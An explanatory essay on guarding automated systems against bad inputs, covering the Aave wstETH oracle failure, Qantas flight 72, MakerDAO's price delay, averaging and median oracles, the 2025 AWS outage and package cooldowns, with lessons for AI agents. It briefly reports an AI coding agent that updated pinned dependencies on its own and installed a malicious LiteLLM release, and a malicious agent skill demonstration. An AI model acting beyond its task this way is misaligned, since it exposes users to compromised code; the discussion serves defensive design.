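Chaos Labs set out the arithmetic in its *Post-Mortem*. The stored reference rate was 1.1572 and dated from early 2024. The program correctly worked out that it should be 1.2282, the rate of seven days before. That was a rise of 6.1%, and the contract allowed 3%:

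1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

So the reference rate went to 1.1919, but no such limit applied to the reference date, which moved all the way to 3 March 2026. The contract now treated 1.1919 as the rate from a week ago, although wstETH had passed that level more than a year earlier. The allowance for a week's growth added less than 0.2%, which put the cap at 1.1939, while the live rate was about 1.2288. The contract used the lower figure, as designed, and undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%.

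| | Before the update | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Reference date | early 2024 | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Cap on 10 March | about 1.39 | about 1.23 | 1.1939 |
| Live rate | about 1.2288 | about 1.2288 | about 1.2288 |

(The first two caps follow from the formula. The reported 1.1939 fits a growth limit of about 8.7% a year. The earlier limit was 9.68%, and the program could change it by a tenth per update, so it may have lowered the limit at the same time. Chaos Labs doesn't give the figure.)

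The table also shows why the rate limit didn't help. The limit held the rise in the reference rate to 3%, but what happened to borrowers depended on the cap, which dropped by about 14% in one transaction without breaking any rule.

The liquidations hit borrowers who had posted wstETH and borrowed ether in E-Mode, a setting that allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. Because these two prices rarely diverge, many of the borrowers kept their health factors below about 1.029, which was low enough to expose them to liquidation that day. Bots seized 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) counts 47 liquidations, all within about two minutes, and finds that all the loans had been sound one block before the update.

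The liquidation bonus in E-Mode is only 1%. Most of the loss arose because the false price also determined how much wstETH a liquidator received for each ether of debt repaid. Chaos Labs puts the total gain at about 499 ETH, of which 116 came from bonuses and fees and 382 from the underpricing. LlamaRisk estimates that borrowers lost $1.03 million. Aave had no bad debt, because underpricing collateral makes lenders safer at the borrowers' expense.

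LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but they were already over. Chaos Labs cut the borrowing limit for wstETH to a single token so nobody could borrow it at the false price, then worked with BGD to correct the reference by hand. The wrong price lasted 4 hours and 8 minutes. Rekt reports a proposed refund of 512 ETH, of which Aave had recovered about 155, leaving its treasury to pay the rest.

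### Two accounts of the cause

Chaos Labs called the failure a configuration problem and denied that it showed a flaw in the cap or in its own program, which it said had "correctly targeted the intended configuration". By its account, the contract limited one setting but not the one paired with it. A follow-up to the firm's *Post-Mortem* added that the reference had gone more than a year without an update. In a normal week the rate rises by 0.06–0.08%, so a required jump of 6.1% "is therefore not something that would emerge" in routine upkeep. Chaos Labs described the case as narrow but accepted responsibility as the operator.

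LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply in the same discussion, places the fault in Chaos Labs' program. The contract's 3% limit was fixed and public. A program that writes updates for that contract has to produce ones that still make sense after the limit applies, and Chaos Labs' program did not. LlamaRisk also points out that the failure was deterministic, so anyone who ran the update on a copy of the blockchain would have seen it.

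LlamaRisk's argument is stronger. The program was meant to fix stale references, so a large first jump was the normal starting condition rather than an edge case. Figures that LlamaRisk (2026) published seven weeks later support this. On Ethereum, the references for seven other tokens needed to rise by between 5.4% and 6.7%, so the first automatic update to any of them would have hit the same 3% limit. Rekt also relays a report that the program had computed a similar mismatch for wstETH a month earlier, before it was connected to the contract, and that nobody had noticed.

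Still, the contract was partly at fault. Its rules, as listed by LlamaRisk, require a new reference rate to be no higher than the live rate and a new reference date to be between a week and 180 days old. A reference rate that is far too low would satisfy all of these rules. The 180-day rule even blocked the most obvious repair, pairing 1.1919 with the date when wstETH was actually at that rate, because that date was over a year earlier. Chaos Labs instead plans to calculate a substitute date that yields the intended cap. By the formula, 1.1919 would have needed a date about four months back. The originally proposed limit of 5% would have reduced the error but not prevented it. The reference would have reached 1.2151, leaving the cap about 1% below the live rate.

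### Simulation, worst cases and a second signature

LlamaRisk proposed that every automated program with power over prices should simulate its update before sending it. For the cap, this means checking whether the new cap is above the live rate. That comparison takes little computation and would have stopped this update. Chaos Labs has promised such a check, with an added margin for expected growth.

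A forum member suggested going further and pausing liquidations whenever the cap pushes a price down abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must be able to sit below the live rate to stop an attacker who has inflated that rate. The objection is correct about a permanent pause rule, but an attack begins with the live rate jumping above a steady cap, whereas on 10 March the cap fell while the live rate was steady. A test that runs only when someone changes the cap can distinguish the two. If an attack is under way at that moment, the update waits and the old cap remains in force.

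LlamaRisk's most useful proposal is probably to review the most extreme update a program's limits permit before any such program goes live. The reviewer needs to see only the limits, not the program's code. For wstETH, the calculation takes a minute. If the reference rate stayed at 1.1572 and its date moved to a week ago, the cap would be about 1.159, roughly 5.7% below the live rate. The contract's listed rules would have allowed that update, and the gap would have been twice as large as in the actual incident.

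The remaining proposal was to add a co-signer. LlamaRisk offered to take the role, so it was also arguing for more authority for itself at the expense of a rival adviser. A second signature helps only if the co-signer runs a check that the first signer didn't. In the Moonwell case, several reviewers and a governance vote approved the faulty update.

It got that authority within weeks. Chaos Labs left Aave in April 2026 and switched off its automated programs. The Defiant's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment* describes a dispute over budgets and the firm's role, not the March incident, as the background. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) reports that manual changes to risk settings now require signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company behind the protocol.

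That brought back the drift that automation was supposed to fix. On 28 April LlamaRisk listed 21 caps that were already loose enough for an attack to leave bad debt, or would be within a month. The worst was the cap on sUSDe, a dollar token that earns interest, which was 52% above the live rate. Aave let users borrow up to 94% of the token's value, so an attacker who drove the rate up to the cap could have borrowed up to about $143 against $100 of real collateral. LlamaRisk proposed refreshing all 21 references by hand and cutting sUSDe's growth limit from 50% to about 11%.

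### Qantas flight 72

A limit on movement also needs a rule for what happens after it blocks an input. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising near Western Australia when its computers twice pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces this to a filter that had worked well for years.

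The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls, so the flight computers respond by lowering the nose. They normally used the average of the first two units' readings and limited how fast this average could change. When either reading strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the reading was still too far off after a second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.

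When the 1.2-second hold expired, the computers took one new average without applying the speed limit or comparing the three units for that sample. A single short spike would have ended by then and done no harm, but the first unit on flight 72 was producing repeated spikes. One triggered the hold and ended too soon for the computers to drop the unit, and another was present when the hold expired.

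Airbus reconstructed the first dive by simulation. The true angle was 2.3°, and the false reading was 50.6°. Their average, about 26°, entered the calculation directly. The spike ended about 0.4 seconds later, but the speed limit was back in force by then, so the figure fell gradually and the false alarm continued after the false reading had stopped. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls could not affect the aircraft's pitch. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

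Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could rely on a remembered value while manoeuvring. The computers then had to take a new reading, and they accepted it unchecked, even though the first reading after a fault most needed a check. The contract that rejects a real crash and stays at $2,000 has the same problem over a longer period. It can't use a remembered value forever, so the designer must decide how to let new ones back in.

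Airbus added the hold after a 1991 test flight in which two sensors on the same side of the aircraft were wrong at the same time and the older algorithm rejected the correct one. Airbus considered spikes in its safety assessment and concluded that no single faulty unit could defeat the new design. This fault would not have significantly affected Airbus types without the hold, such as the A320. The flaw caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which the investigators found to be within the permitted risk, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

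Software around an AI agent often has a similar gap. It commonly rejects an odd answer, asks the model again and accepts the second reply. If a misleading document caused the first answer and the model is still reading it, the second reply will probably be wrong too, so it should be checked at least as strictly as the first.

### Which AI outputs have a distance

An acceptance bound requires a distance, a number for how far the new output is from the old one. For a budget, the obvious choice is the percentage change. If an agent resets a company's advertising budget every day, the payment software can refuse any rise above 20%. But smaller rises can still add up to a dangerous one, since 19% a day more than triples the budget in a week. The company would also want a growth cap, measured from a figure that a person approves and renews on a schedule, so that the cap doesn't drift like Aave's.

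The change between two scores can also be measured, but its size can mislead. A fraud score that goes from 1 to 3 out of 100 has tripled, yet the change means little, while a move from 49 to 51 may decide whether a payment goes through. When a score feeds a yes-or-no decision, a consumer learns more from checking whether the decision has flipped than from the size of the change.

A limit on sudden increases in a drug dosage is sensible, but decreases can't simply be left free, as they are under BGD's one-way cap, because stopping some drugs abruptly is dangerous. Blocking sudden decreases is also risky, since a patient with a severe reaction may need to stop at once. Keeping the last dose when a change is blocked is itself a treatment decision, so the blocked change should go to a clinician.

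The Aave case applies most directly to configuration, since the faulty update was a change of settings by an automated program. Separate limits on each setting can still allow a large combined change. If an agent may raise both the number of servers and the size of each server by 50%, the bill can rise by 125% without breaking either limit. The remedy is to calculate the result that matters, here the bill, and limit that. LlamaRisk's worst-case review also suits agents, because reviewers can list the settings an agent may change and work out what happens at the extremes, even though they cannot read a language model's future behaviour from its code. On-off settings, such as whether logging is enabled, need separate treatment because they cannot be changed in small steps.

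Limiting how much text or code may change is of little use. Software can easily count changed characters or score how similar two passages are, but neither number measures the effect of the change. Removing "not" from "do not install this library" is a tiny edit that reverses the instruction. At Moonwell, one missing multiplication lowered a price by 99.95%.

For code, an agent can often get around this by running the old and new versions on a copy of the system, with the same inputs, and limiting how much their outputs may differ. That comparison would have exposed Moonwell's error at once. It detects only misbehaviour that the chosen inputs trigger, so a patch that misbehaves on one particular date would probably pass.

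A limit on how far an input may move doesn't work for a legal memo or a medical summary. Many such outputs answer a question that nobody has asked before, so there is no earlier version to compare them with. Where an earlier version exists, a complete reversal may be the right answer, for example because a court has overturned the ruling the old memo relied on.

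## Delays, averages over time and limits on stale data

During a waiting period, the consumer holds an input for a set time before acting on it, in the hope that someone finds any error first. This does not require measuring how far apart two inputs are, so the consumer can apply it to a legal memo as easily as to a price. Averaging over time also delays the effect of a new reading, by mixing it with older ones. Both guards make the consumer act on older information, whereas an age limit makes it refuse information that is too old. A designer who uses them together must decide how much delay to tolerate.

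### MakerDAO's one-hour queue

MakerDAO, a lending protocol that became Sky in 2024, lends a dollar token called DAI against collateral such as ether. Its prices pass through a contract called the Oracle Security Module before they reach the loans. Sky's *OSM (Oracle Security Module)* describes two slots in that contract, one for the current price, which the lending contracts use, and one for a queued price. Once an hour, anyone may call the update function, which moves the queued price into the current slot and reads a new price from the feed into the queue.

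Suppose the feed gives a false price of $200 at 13:00:

| Time of update | Current price | Queued price |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $2,000 | $1,990 |
| 13:00 | $1,990 | $200 (false) |
| 14:00 | $200 (false) | next reading |

The false price is on the ledger for an hour, but no loan depends on it yet. An authorised account can call a stop during that hour, which blocks further updates and leaves $1,990 in force. It can also void the module, which blocks updates and erases both prices, so the lending contracts find no valid price. Sky recommends the stop when only the queued price is false, and the void when the false price is already current.

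Restarting takes care because the stop leaves the $200 in the queue. If someone simply lifts the stop, the next update makes $200 the current price. A void empties the queue, so the loans have no price until two updates have passed. The flight computers on Qantas 72 were similarly vulnerable when the hold ended.

The queue also delays every true price. A reading is an hour old when it takes effect and nearly two hours old when the next one replaces it.

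A false price can take effect before the full hour has passed, because the contract rounds the time of each update down to the hour. If nobody calls the 14:00 update until 14:50, the price read then can become current at 15:00, after ten minutes in the queue. Sky accepted this so that watchers would know when to look and one transaction could update every asset. Anyone can call a late update, but on a congested network the call may not get through.

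### Who can stop a queued price

Kunkel, St.Louis and Christensen (2020), in *MIP10*, MakerDAO's former rulebook for oracles, gave the reason for the delay: it lets the protocol's governing token holders take emergency action. If nobody acts, the $200 price does the same damage an hour later. The delay helps only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time left in the queue

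In October 2020 MakerDAO considered removing the power to freeze prices immediately, because attackers could use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within one transaction, to gain enough voting tokens to freeze prices themselves. A frozen price is valuable to an attacker in a falling market because the protocol keeps lending against the collateral's earlier, higher value. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed removing this power and raising the general delay on governance decisions from 12 to 72 hours, which meant that a vote to stop a false price would have taken effect about three days too late.

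Sky already has a fast stop for prices. Its *Security Mechanisms* says that prices are delayed by one hour and that Chronicle, the company that supplies them, can freeze the feed before a queued price becomes active. Ordinary governance decisions take far longer. MakerDAO's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) asked voters in April to raise the delay on these decisions from 24 to 48 hours, and Yearn's *Sky — USDS & sUSDS* (2026) listed the setting as 48 hours in May.

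Token holders can act faster through ready-made emergency contracts that skip this delay. They must first vote to give the right contract authority, and they have less than an hour to do it. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the DSS Emergency Spells Smart Contracts* (2025) found that the version meant to stop the modules for all assets would have failed completely if it encountered one incompatible contract. Sky fixed the fault before the audit ended. The module's documentation also mentions shutting down the whole protocol as a last resort, but *Security Mechanisms* calls that option deprecated.

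In practice, the hour is useful mainly if Chronicle reacts. This is awkward because Chronicle would have to catch an error in its own feed. An intruder in its systems might be able to both send a false price and block the stop, unless the company keeps those powers separate.

An hour's delay may not be enough for people to catch a wrong price unaided, even though the alarms at Moonwell and Aave were quick. At Aave, liquidations revealed the error, and a price still in a queue doesn't cause any. Someone has to examine the value before it does harm, which is harder. Moonwell's voters, for example, approved a faulty update. A program could compare each queued price with prices on several exchanges in seconds, leaving most of the hour for a person to decide what to do.

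### March 2020: a delay on true prices

Delayed price updates can do harm even when no price is false. In March 2020, the crypto market crashed and the Ethereum network became congested. According to Stablewatch's *sky protocol a central bank for the open economy*, transaction fees rose so high that price oracles couldn't update on time. MakerDAO auctioned the collateral of failing loans, and 36% of the auctions received no bids. Ether worth $8.32 million sold for 0 DAI, and the protocol was left with $5.67 million of bad debt.

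The one-hour price delay made liquidations start late, when the ether backing each loan had already fallen further, and congestion then delayed prices beyond the planned hour. But these delays don't explain why anyone could buy ether for nothing, since it still had a market price that day. Auction proceeds depend on the bids, so an auction without competing bidders would have failed in the same way even with an instant oracle.

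The ether that sold for nothing was worth more than the entire bad debt. If bidders had paid 70% of its value, the auctions would have raised another $5.8 million. Failed auctions could therefore account for the whole loss, with the delay making it worse. High fees probably kept some bidders out, so congestion probably contributed to the failed auctions as well as the delay.

The hourly update may also have added to the problem by causing many auctions to start at once. When the price moves in one step, every loan whose liquidation price lies between the old and new values fails at the same moment, and the resulting auctions compete for the same bidders.

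The delay harmed MakerDAO that day without protecting it, because the falling prices were real and there was no false price to block. Sky still accepts this tradeoff. In its bug bounty rules on Immunefi, it treats liquidation delays of tens of minutes as acceptable because the oracle design already includes a long delay.

### Averaging a price over a window

A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, counts each price in proportion to how long it lasted:

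TWAP = (price 1 × duration 1 + price 2 × duration 2 + …) ÷ total duration

Contracts often use an average over time for tokens priced from an exchange on the blockchain itself, where one large trade can move the price. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) puts this method's share of that market at around 60%.

A 30-minute window on Ethereum holds 150 blocks, at 12 seconds a block. If ether trades at $2,000 in 149 of them and an attacker pushes it to $20,000 in one, the arithmetic mean is (149 × 2,000 + 20,000) ÷ 150 = $2,120, which is 6% too high. Some oracles instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the 150 prices and takes the 150th root. That gives 2,000 × 10^(1/150), or about $2,031, which is 1.5% too high.

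The drawback of averaging is that it responds slowly to real price changes. If ether falls 20% to $1,600 and stays there, the arithmetic mean shows only a 10% fall after 15 minutes. Bots can liquidate the loan in the first section below $1,875, but they would have to wait more than nine minutes for the mean to fall that far.

A median, the middle value of the 150, reacts differently again:

| What happened in the window | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
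|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the price for one block | +6.0% | +1.5% | 0 |
| A tenth of the price for one block | −0.6% | −1.5% | 0 |
| Ten times the price for ten blocks | +60% | +17% | 0 |
| True 20% fall 10 minutes ago | −6.7% | −7.2% | 0 |
| True 20% fall 20 minutes ago | −13.3% | −13.8% | −20% |

The geometric mean resists false highs much better than the arithmetic mean, but it is weaker against false lows. One block can't lower the arithmetic mean by more than 0.67%, even at a price of zero, while the geometric mean has no such limit. Of the two, the geometric mean is therefore better when the main concern is inflated collateral, and the arithmetic mean is better when it is wrongful liquidations. The median ignores brief distortions in either direction, but it also misses a real crash for half the window and then reflects the full drop at once.

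### Holding a false price across several blocks

At a liquidation threshold of 0.8, a borrower who plans to default profits only if the contract overvalues the collateral by more than 25%. A tenfold false price must last five blocks to raise the arithmetic mean that far, and 15 blocks to do the same to the geometric mean. Larger distortions take fewer blocks, and a hundredfold price lasting one block raises the arithmetic mean by 66% but the geometric mean by only 3%.

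Strict time weighting gives no weight to a price that appears and disappears within one transaction, so a flash loan alone can't move a strictly time-weighted average. Bai and colleagues nevertheless list flash loans among the attacks on time-weighted average price (TWAP) oracles. An oracle that samples the price in the middle of a transaction would still be exposed. To move a strictly time-weighted average, the attacker has to keep the false price in place until at least the next block. In the meantime, other traders can sell to the attacker at the inflated price, which costs the attacker money and pushes the price back.

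Whoever assembles a block chooses which transactions go into it. An attacker who controls several blocks in a row can leave out the trades that would correct a false price, and so hold that price much more cheaply. The protection from an averaging window therefore depends on both its length and how likely one party is to control consecutive blocks.

Bai and colleagues assume that an attacker can corrupt only a limited number of the prices in the window. A median resists manipulation until about half the prices are false, or roughly 75 blocks in the example. Storing every price on the ledger is expensive, so their design, Ormer, estimates the median from a fixed amount of storage. It combines a longer and a shorter window to reduce the lag. In tests on 4.13 million exchange prices from January 2022 to September 2023, Ormer's average error was 15.3% smaller than a TWAP's and its delay was 49.3%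 shorter. Its security still depends on the assumed limit, because an attacker who held the price for most of the window would defeat a median too.

An AI agent can average fraud scores or server response times, but not text. Averaging works only if errors are brief. If a planted document misleads a model for a week, the average of that week's scores will also be wrong.

### Refusing old inputs

A consumer can enforce an age limit with a simple test:

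accept the input if current time − time of observation ≤ maximum age

*A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (Kamat, 2026) compares prices from the oracle network Pyth with those on the exchange OKX for bitcoin, ether and SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, over 57 days from May to July 2026. Across 164,002 observations, the Pyth prices had a median lag of 2 seconds, but 21.4% were at least 5 seconds old. Older prices tended to be further from the exchange price, with a correlation of about 0.28 between lag and the size of the gap.

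That correlation is real but modest. A straight-line relationship with lag accounts for about 8% of the variation in the gap (the correlation squared), so an age limit removes some bad prices but leaves many others. Kamat presents the correlation only as an association, and a turbulent market could plausibly cause both late updates and large gaps.

The longest lags also overlapped. On seven occasions, all three prices were more than 60 seconds old at the same time, and the longest episode lasted 213 seconds. A contract with a 60-second age limit would have rejected all three prices each time, so it would have needed a fallback outside that network.

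An age limit is harder to set for a feed that publishes only when the price moves or when a fixed time, called the heartbeat, has passed since the last update. With an hourly heartbeat, a ten-minute limit stops the agent needlessly in every calm hour, while a limit just above an hour can let it act on a price from before a crash if the feed failed after publishing that price.

A limit on stale data also has to count from when the data was originally recorded. MakerDAO's module delays prices by an hour, so a price that became current one minute ago is 61 minutes old, but a consumer that counts from the last update would treat it as fresh. The problem is worse with AI outputs, because a model can write a summary today from documents that are a year old, and the summary's date doesn't show the age of the facts. Agents should keep the dates of the source documents with the text and apply the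 limit to the oldest fact that matters.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An input can also go stale between the check and the action, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two automated systems that maintain the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. The other, the Enactor, runs as three independent copies that put the plans into effect.

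Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere, then started a clean-up that deletes very old plans. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address in the region. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one.

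The clean-up then deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. This removed every machine's address from the record, and customers could no longer connect. Leaving the old plan in place would probably have done less damage, since some of the machines it listed would still have been working. The deletion also prevented the automation from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They restored it after about two and a half hours.

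The usual remedy is to repeat the comparison as part of the write itself, so that the system replaces a stored plan only if the new one has a higher number. A smart contract needs no extra mechanism for this, because it can check a price's age and act on the price in a single transaction. AI agents are more exposed to changes between the check and the write. A coding agent may read a file, work for ten minutes and then save its own version over a colleague's newer edit. Checking immediately before saving that the file is unchanged makes this less likely, and a version-control system that rejects the conflicting change prevents it.

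An age limit prolonged the same outage. AWS manages the physical servers behind its rental machines through leases, which a program renews by checking in with each server every few minutes. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so during the outage leases expired on servers that were running normally. AWS treats a server without a lease as unavailable for new customers. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for bringing the servers back, and they needed another three hours to restore the leases.

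Later that morning, health checks flipped between pass and fail, so AWS's load balancers repeatedly removed working machines and put them back. Requiring several failures in a row before removing a machine, a crude form of averaging, might have reduced this.

### Waiting before installing new software

Programmers build software from packages in public registries, and update tools fetch new versions automatically. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version, those tools can spread it within minutes. With a waiting period, often called a cooldown, the tools ignore any version younger than a set age.

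In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. Since every other release was gone within 2.5 days, a three-day wait would have kept out the same 40 in this sample.

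The five releases that lasted longer than one day came from two attacks, so the shorter, one-day wait would have fully stopped the other ten of the 12. A separate check, which looks for releases with weaker proof of origin than the package's earlier ones, flagged all five. But an attacker who expected that check could often have supplied the missing proof.

Other samples are less favourable. *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined had a window of under a week. All such counts include only discovered and documented attacks, so they probably overstate the protection from waiting. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* separates the March 2026 attack on the security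 scanner Trivy from two others that month because the Trivy attackers overwrote existing versions. A rule that checks only a version's original date would let those through.

Few projects had chosen to delay updates before GitHub made a delay the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. By the end of April 2026, 135 had tried its cooldown setting, which delays updates, and seven days was the most common choice. In July, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default. It exempts security updates, because delaying them would leave known flaws unpatched (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

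Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait depend on others to install the bad version first and get hacked, so the system would stop working if everyone waited. The question of who inspects the queue arises here too. GitHub answers that researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases, and they don't need to wait for victims. That is a good answer for malware a scanner can recognise, but Paterson is right about malware that can be detected only on a victim's machine, which would just be discovered later if everyone waited.

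AI coding agents can bypass a wait on new releases if it is set only in a tool they don't use. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an agent that decided by itself to update a project's list of exact package versions, which pulled in and ran a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. A wait set only in Dependabot would not have applied, because the agent didn't go through Dependabot. It is better to set the wait in the package manager, the program that performs the installation. Willison (2026) lists several package managers that added the option between October 2025 and February 2026. The details of each option need checking. In recent versions of the package manager pnpm, a one-day wait is the default, but pnpm accepts a younger release if no older one fits, unless the user has set the wait explicitly.

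Waiting before the first installation is also not enough if the code can change afterwards. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration using a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The script named a package without fixing its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong because the malicious version did not exist yet, but the agent would have fetched it on a later run. Fixing the version prevents this with almost no effort. Otherwise, the age rule has to apply every time the script runs.

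### Which agent actions can wait

A delay is worthwhile when it does little harm and something is likely to expose an error before the delay ends. The table gives rough judgements for some common actions.

| Agent action | Tolerable wait | What could expose an error in time |
|---|---|---|
| Routine package update | Days | Scanners, researchers, the maintainers |
| First payment to a new account | Hours to a day | A call to the supplier |
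| Permanent deletion of records | Weeks | Users who miss the records |
| Fix for a flaw under attack | Almost none | Automated tests |
| Blocking a suspicious card payment | None | Nothing, before the payment goes through |
| Liquidation in a crash | Minutes at most | Comparison with other prices |

An agent can split some actions into steps. It can hide records today and delete them in a month, or block a card at once and wait until a person has reviewed the case before deciding whether to close the account. The delay can also depend on the direction of the change. An agent that manages permissions can revoke access immediately and wait a day before granting it, provided that a wrongful revocation does little harm. MakerDAO's price freeze, by contrast, could do a lot of harm if triggered wrongly.

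Any check an agent makes before a wait will be old by the time it acts. If it matches an invoice to a purchase order on Monday and holds the payment until Tuesday, someone may have cancelled the order in between. The payment system should repeat the match as part of sending the money.

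## Combining several sources into one value

A consumer can ask several sources the same question at once and combine their answers into one value. Unlike a waiting period, this aggregation can neutralise an error within seconds. How well it works depends on the rule for combining the answers and on how many sources are wrong at the same time.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose five sources report the price of ether as $1,990, $1,995, $2,000, $2,005 and $2,010. The mean is the sum of the reports divided by five, and the median is the middle report. A trimmed mean drops a set number of reports from each end, in this case one, and averages the rest. All three give $2,000.

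Now let the sources misplace a decimal point one after another, starting with the highest, so that $2,010 arrives as $20,100.

| Reports ten times too high | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One | $5,618 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Two | $9,227 | $8,015 | $2,000 |
| Three | $12,827 | $14,015 | $20,000 |

A single wild report nearly triples the mean. The trimmed mean stays close to the correct value as long as it drops every wild report, and the median does so until the wild reports are a majority. After that, the median has the largest error of the three, because no correct report is averaged into it.

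### Why a minority can't push the median out of range

Let f be the largest number of sources that may be dishonest (including hacked or broken ones). If the list has at least 2f + 1 reports, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports.

To see why, suppose the median were above every honest report. At least f + 1 reports are equal to the median or higher, so all of these would be dishonest. But at most f reports are dishonest, so this can't happen. The same argument from the other end shows that the median can't be below every honest report.

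This method works even if nobody knows which reports are dishonest. Three reports are enough to tolerate one bad source, and five are enough for two.

Chainlink relies on this property, known as validity, for its ether price on Ethereum. That feed has 31 nodes and tolerates up to 10 dishonest ones. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Validity Is Not Enough*, a paper at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describe a round of its Off-Chain Reporting protocol:

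1. A pseudo-random function makes one node the leader, and the leader asks all 31 nodes for a price.
2. Each node fetches a price from its own data source, signs it and sends it to the leader.
3. Once 21 reports have arrived, the leader waits through a short grace period so that slower nodes can still take part and earn their fee.
4. The leader sorts the reports and sends the list, with its signatures, to every node.
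5. Each node verifies the signatures and checks whether the update trigger or the heartbeat calls for a new price. If so, it signs the list.
6. When 11 nodes have signed, the leader circulates the signed report and the nodes pass copies to each other.
7. Once 11 nodes confirm that they have it, the nodes send the report to the blockchain. The contract there accepts the first valid one, and its median becomes the price.

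The leader waits for only 21 reports because ten dishonest nodes might send none, in which case a 22nd might never arrive. The proof requires 2f + 1 reports, which is also 21. The 11 signatures ensure that at least one honest node has checked the list.

### How wide the honest range can be

Validity keeps the price inside the honest range but doesn't limit how wide that range can be. Zhai and colleagues measured the width in 84,097 rounds of the ether feed between March 2021 and June 2025.

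In some rounds, the median clearly kept extreme reports from distorting the price. In one, two nodes reported ether at about $27 billion while the other 29 put it between $3,862 and $3,892. To estimate how far honest nodes disagree, the researchers excluded rounds with such outliers and rounds with missing reports, which left 72,711 rounds. The widest range among honest nodes was $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, or 13.13% of the median price. Nodes query different data sources at slightly different moments, and the market was moving fast. On one exchange, ether's price changed by 10.59% within the surrounding 13 blocks, less than three minutes.

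Dishonest nodes can exploit that width. If ten of them report absurdly high prices, the median of all 31 reports is the 16th lowest of the 21 honest ones, instead of one near their middle. A dishonest leader can push the median higher still by pretending that only 21 reports arrived and sending out the ten false ones with the 11 highest honest ones. The median of that list is the highest honest report, and nobody can prove that the leader threw the others away.

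The researchers simulated both attacks on the historical rounds, averaging over the possible choices of ten dishonest nodes. The largest upward shift was 3.57% with an honest leader and 8.47% with a dishonest one. With a dishonest leader, the largest downward shift was 6.79%, slightly more than the 6.25% drop that the loan in the first section can withstand. In every case the price stayed within the honest range, as promised.

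These figures describe the worst rounds on record. Even with a dishonest leader, the upward shift stayed below about 0.5% in nine rounds out of ten, no more than the error the update trigger already permits. The 8.47% figure also depends on how the study separated honest reports from faulty ones, and it falls to 6.06% under the strictest filter. The attack would require ten operators, all chosen by Chainlink, to collude. The study simulates that collusion and reports no actual case of it.

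But the wide ranges come in volatile minutes, when many loans fail. Aave used the price from the round with the widest range in 13 liquidations of ether collateral. By pushing that price down, dishonest nodes could have given the liquidators up to 175 extra ether, worth about $565,000.

One remedy the paper tests is a variant of the trimmed mean that drops the f highest and f lowest reports and averages every f-th report of those left, where f is the number of dishonest nodes the network must withstand. In a network of 5f + 1 nodes, false reports can move the result across at most a third of the range of honest reports, while they can move a median across nearly all of it. The extra computation raises the fee by about 5%. The larger drawback is that the method needs more nodes to withstand the same number of dishonest ones. With 31 nodes, Chainlink could promise to withstand only six dishonest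 ones, and would need 51 nodes to keep its current promise of ten.

An agent that collects verdicts instead of prices faces the same problem. Suppose it asks five scanners whether a software package is safe and follows the majority, and an attacker controls two of the five. By the argument above, at least one honest scanner must agree with the winning verdict. But if the honest scanners split two to one for "unsafe", the attacker's votes make the result "safe" by three to two. The attacker cannot change the result when all three honest scanners agree, but honest scanners are more likely to disagree on borderline packages, where the agent most needs help.

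### Making manipulation expensive

The validity proof assumes a fixed number of bad reports. But an attacker with money can choose how many prices to distort and by how much, so a designer may prefer to look for the rule that makes distortion most expensive.

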